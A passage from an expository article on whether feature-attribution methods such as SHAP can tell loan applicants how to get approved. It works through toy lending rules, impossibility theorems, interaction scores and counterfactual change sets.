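If each fault is present independently in half of applicants, each lender denies 7/16 of them. The four faults play interchangeable roles, so for an applicant with all four, each fault has a Shapley value of 9/64 at every lender. To be approved, this applicant has to fix one fault from each pair. A rule that uses only the scores selects the same two faults at all three lenders, because the scores are the same. Those two faults form a pair at one of the lenders, and fixing them there leaves the other pair in place. So no such rule can give a correct minimal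 remedy at all three lenders. The same is true of any attribution method that treats interchangeable features alike.

If the faults were not equally common, the scores would usually differ between the lenders. Someone with a list of possible lending rules could then use the scores to identify the lender's rule, but an applicant has no such list.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result for flexible models with continuous features, and it holds for almost any reference. It covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The scores must add up to the difference from the reference, and if a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score must depend only on its own effect. Suppose we use a feature's score to test whether the model's output rises or falls as that feature increases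 near the person's value. For any such test, the worst-case rate of recognising rising models and the worst-case rate of recognising falling ones add up to at most 1, which guessing also achieves.

We can see why in a model with one feature, where the Shapley value is the person's score minus the average score in the reference. Two models can both give the person 0.5 even if, near that person, the score rises with the feature in one model and falls in the other. If we adjust both models for people further away until each has an average of 0.3, the Shapley value is 0.2 in both, although the models respond in opposite ways to a small change. This only requires the reference to include some people outside the region where we fixed the models' behaviour.

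The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight standard datasets. They checked whether each method correctly predicted if raising or lowering a feature, by up to a tenth of its range, would increase the output more. SHAP did little better than guessing. LIME and simple gradients could do better on the simpler tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The tests measured how small changes to a feature affect the score, so they don't show how often SHAP would suggest the wrong direction for crossing a threshold. They still suggest that the problem extends beyond specially constructed rules.

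### Would interactions help?

Another reply is to report how features interact. We can measure how much the effect of two faults together exceeds the sum of their separate effects. We average this over the possible sets of other faults, first within each set size and then across sizes. Against a faultless reference, the interaction between income and debt is +2/3 at Lender A and −2/3 at Lender B. The positive value means that the two faults tend to need each other to produce a denial, and the negative value means that either tends to make the other redundant. Interactions would also distinguish the three lenders that use pairs.

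Pairwise interactions are not always enough. Suppose one lender denies anyone with at least two of the four faults, and another denies anyone with at least three. For an applicant with all four, each fault has a Shapley value of 1/4 at both lenders, and every pairwise interaction is 0. But to get approved, this applicant must fix three faults at the first lender and only two at the second.

Reporting the interactions within every group of features would always settle the question when there is a single reference, but it takes 15 numbers for four features and over a million for twenty. These numbers would encode the model's decision on every combination of the applicant's and the reference's feature values, and few applicants could use them.

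### Would sets help?

Minimal change sets avoid the problem because they are the remedies. Amgoud and Cooper pointed out that these sets still need new values for their features. One decision can also have dozens of minimal change sets.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) also gives a reason to report several options instead of trying to design a better attribution. It proves that for some continuous models, no attribution can always point towards a change that would help the person, when one is within reach, without sometimes jumping when the person's features change slightly.

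For example, suppose the score is x², and people want to raise it by at least 0.5 but can move x by at most 1. Below −0.25 they have to decrease x, and above 0.25 they have to increase it. Between those values, either direction works. An attribution that changes gradually from "decrease" to "increase" must pass through zero there, and a person at that point gets no advice even though both directions would help. A counterfactual can always give a direction, but at some point it has to jump from "decrease" to "increase".

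Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting all the directions that work. In this example, people near the middle would get two directions and everyone else would get one. A direction would appear or disappear at the edges of the middle region, but people with nearly the same x would always share at least one.

Sets therefore seem the best of these replies for an applicant who wants a remedy, but lenders have reasons not to provide them in full. Barocas and colleagues point out that a large and varied collection of counterfactuals could reveal enough to reconstruct the model. An online tool in which applicants test their own changes carries the same risk. If the lender discloses only a few sets, it can choose the ones that suit its own interests, such as changes that lead to a loan at a more profitable interest rate. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders at least disclose how they generate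 explanations, and that the law might oblige them to choose ones in the applicant's interest.
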